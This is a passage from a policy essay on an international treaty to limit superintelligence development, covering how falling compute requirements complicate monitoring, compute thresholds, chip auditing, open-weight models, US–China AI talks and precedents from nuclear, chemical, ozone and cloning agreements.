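| 100,000 H100s | Easy | 12 days | 3 hours |
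| 10,000 H100s | Probably easy | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | Quite difficult | 32 years | 4 months |
| 16 H100s | Very difficult | 200 years | 2 years |

Today a secret project would need about 10,000 chips to get results within a few months, and intelligence agencies could probably find that many. By mid-2029 it would need about 100. A year or two later, a 16-chip cluster would be enough, and nobody has to register clusters that small. Governments could lower the limits, but they would have to divide them by six every year to keep up, and would eventually have to monitor computers that ordinary people own.

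These calculations could be too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, Kaplan was describing most Claude models, not the strongest. Vladimir Nesov made this point in reply to backslashN (2026), who had suggested in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored computers might already be dangerous. Second, many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. If such methods account for much of the recent progress, people restricted to small clusters would gain less than the sixfold estimate implies.

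The rate could also rise, because AI increasingly helps find the improvements. This is the best argument for MIRI's unpopular limits on research. If those limits cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the 2.6 years would become more than 11. Plan A, another proposal for an international slowdown, would instead publish discoveries about training. It assumes that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. As backslashN observed, that assumption looks much weaker after Anthropic's disclosure.

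Anthropic no longer thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is enough. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on that figure alone would miss some capable models and had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the figure in the American bill. If progress is sixfold a year, the lower threshold would offset about 16 months of it.

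Some researchers want to base limits on something other than the size of a training run. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A better algorithm lowers the loss, so developers could not escape this limit just by becoming more efficient. But Kaplan noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which developers train a model to do tasks such as writing code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a much more capable agent.

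Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead have each company log everything its chips do, so that auditors could check what share of the computing went toward making AI more capable. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to verify a general slowdown but not a ban, because for a company with a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days.

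Inspectors have even less power over models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October. Once a company publishes a dangerous model, a limit on training comes too late, because people can copy the model and run it. MIRI's researchers accept this for existing models and would try only to prevent large modifications to them. A ban would therefore have to start before a dangerous model existed, or at most a few months after the first closed one appeared.

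### What China would have to gain

China's government has said more about keeping AI under control than Trump has, but it has not announced any limit on how capable its companies' models may be. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment, mostly to control the chatbots' output. It has also let Chinese companies publish the world's best open-weight models, which suggests it is not very worried about losing control of AI.

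In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

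When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews. They also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. But Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

MIRI's researchers imagine countries reaching their treaty in stages. The first two consist mainly of joint declarations, secure channels between officials and exchanges of information. The United States and China have now done some of this. Negotiations on training limits and chip inspections begin only in the third stage, and neither government has announced any.

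Whether they go further depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is. Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that no one can control, because every state would lose its sovereignty. That is right, but a leader deciding whether to build superintelligence doesn't know whether people will be able to control it.

Suppose a country would gain *W* by building superintelligence first and keeping control of it, and would lose *L* if control failed, which has a probability of *q*. If its rival holds back, building it is worthwhile only if

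(1 − *q*) × *W* > *q* × *L*.

With *q* at 10%, the lower end of Hinton's usual range, a country would do better to hold back if the loss were more than nine times the gain, as human extinction surely would be. But a leader who thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump called it in September, would put *q* near zero and see no reason to hold back.

The result changes if the rival is going to build superintelligence anyway. The country then faces much the same risk of catastrophe whatever it does, so it would rather win the race in case the technology can be controlled. Two governments that fear extinction could therefore still race if neither trusted the other to stop. Inspections therefore matter even if they miss some small violations, as long as they convince each government that the other could not get far ahead in secret.

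### Four precedents

Campaigners often point out that countries have agreed to give up dangerous technologies before. The usual examples are nuclear arms control, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and bans on human cloning.

| Technology | Ease of detection | Who could make it | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fairly easy, because they need large plants and tests shake the ground | States with a major programme; nine have weapons | None for bombs, large for reactors |
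| Chemical weapons | Hard, because ordinary chemical plants can make many of them | Most industrial states; eight declared stockpiles | None for weapons, large for many ingredients |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Fairly easy, because they leave traces in the air | A fairly small number of chemical companies | Moderate, with substitutes available |
| Cloned humans | Hard before a birth | Perhaps any advanced fertility laboratory | Small |
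| Superintelligence | Easy in a huge data centre, hard in a small cluster | A few companies today, more as costs fall | Enormous |

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for detecting violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and inspectors could watch data centres in a similar way. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world has survived those four failures, whereas one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. Models would also be harder to count than warheads because someone can copy a model file in secret.

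The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that countries can accept inspections of private industry. Inspectors verified that members destroyed their declared stockpiles, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Most members also gave up fairly little by joining, because armies had come to see these weapons as of limited use and no company was making money by selling them legally. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would prohibit the product that some of the world's richest companies most want to build.

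Protecting the ozone layer meant taking a profitable product off the market. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, which they had detected by sampling air far from the source. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Secret AI training can't be detected this way. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which made the ban much easier for them to accept. Specialised AI could be a partial substitute for superintelligence in fields such as medicine, but it would not give a country the same military advantage.

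Human cloning is the weakest precedent for a treaty, because the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Even so, many countries have banned it and nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. Encouragingly, such restraint can last without inspectors. But few people want a cloned child, and a scientist who made one would gain notoriety and perhaps go to prison, whereas a company that built superintelligence might control a market worth trillions of dollars.

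The Montreal Protocol's most useful lesson may be how it got countries to join. Members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. MIRI's treaty would copy this by letting only members buy AI chips and the machines that make them. Most countries would find it hard to refuse to join, since they cannot make advanced chips themselves. The restriction would put less pressure on China, which is building its own chip industry and is the country whose membership matters most.
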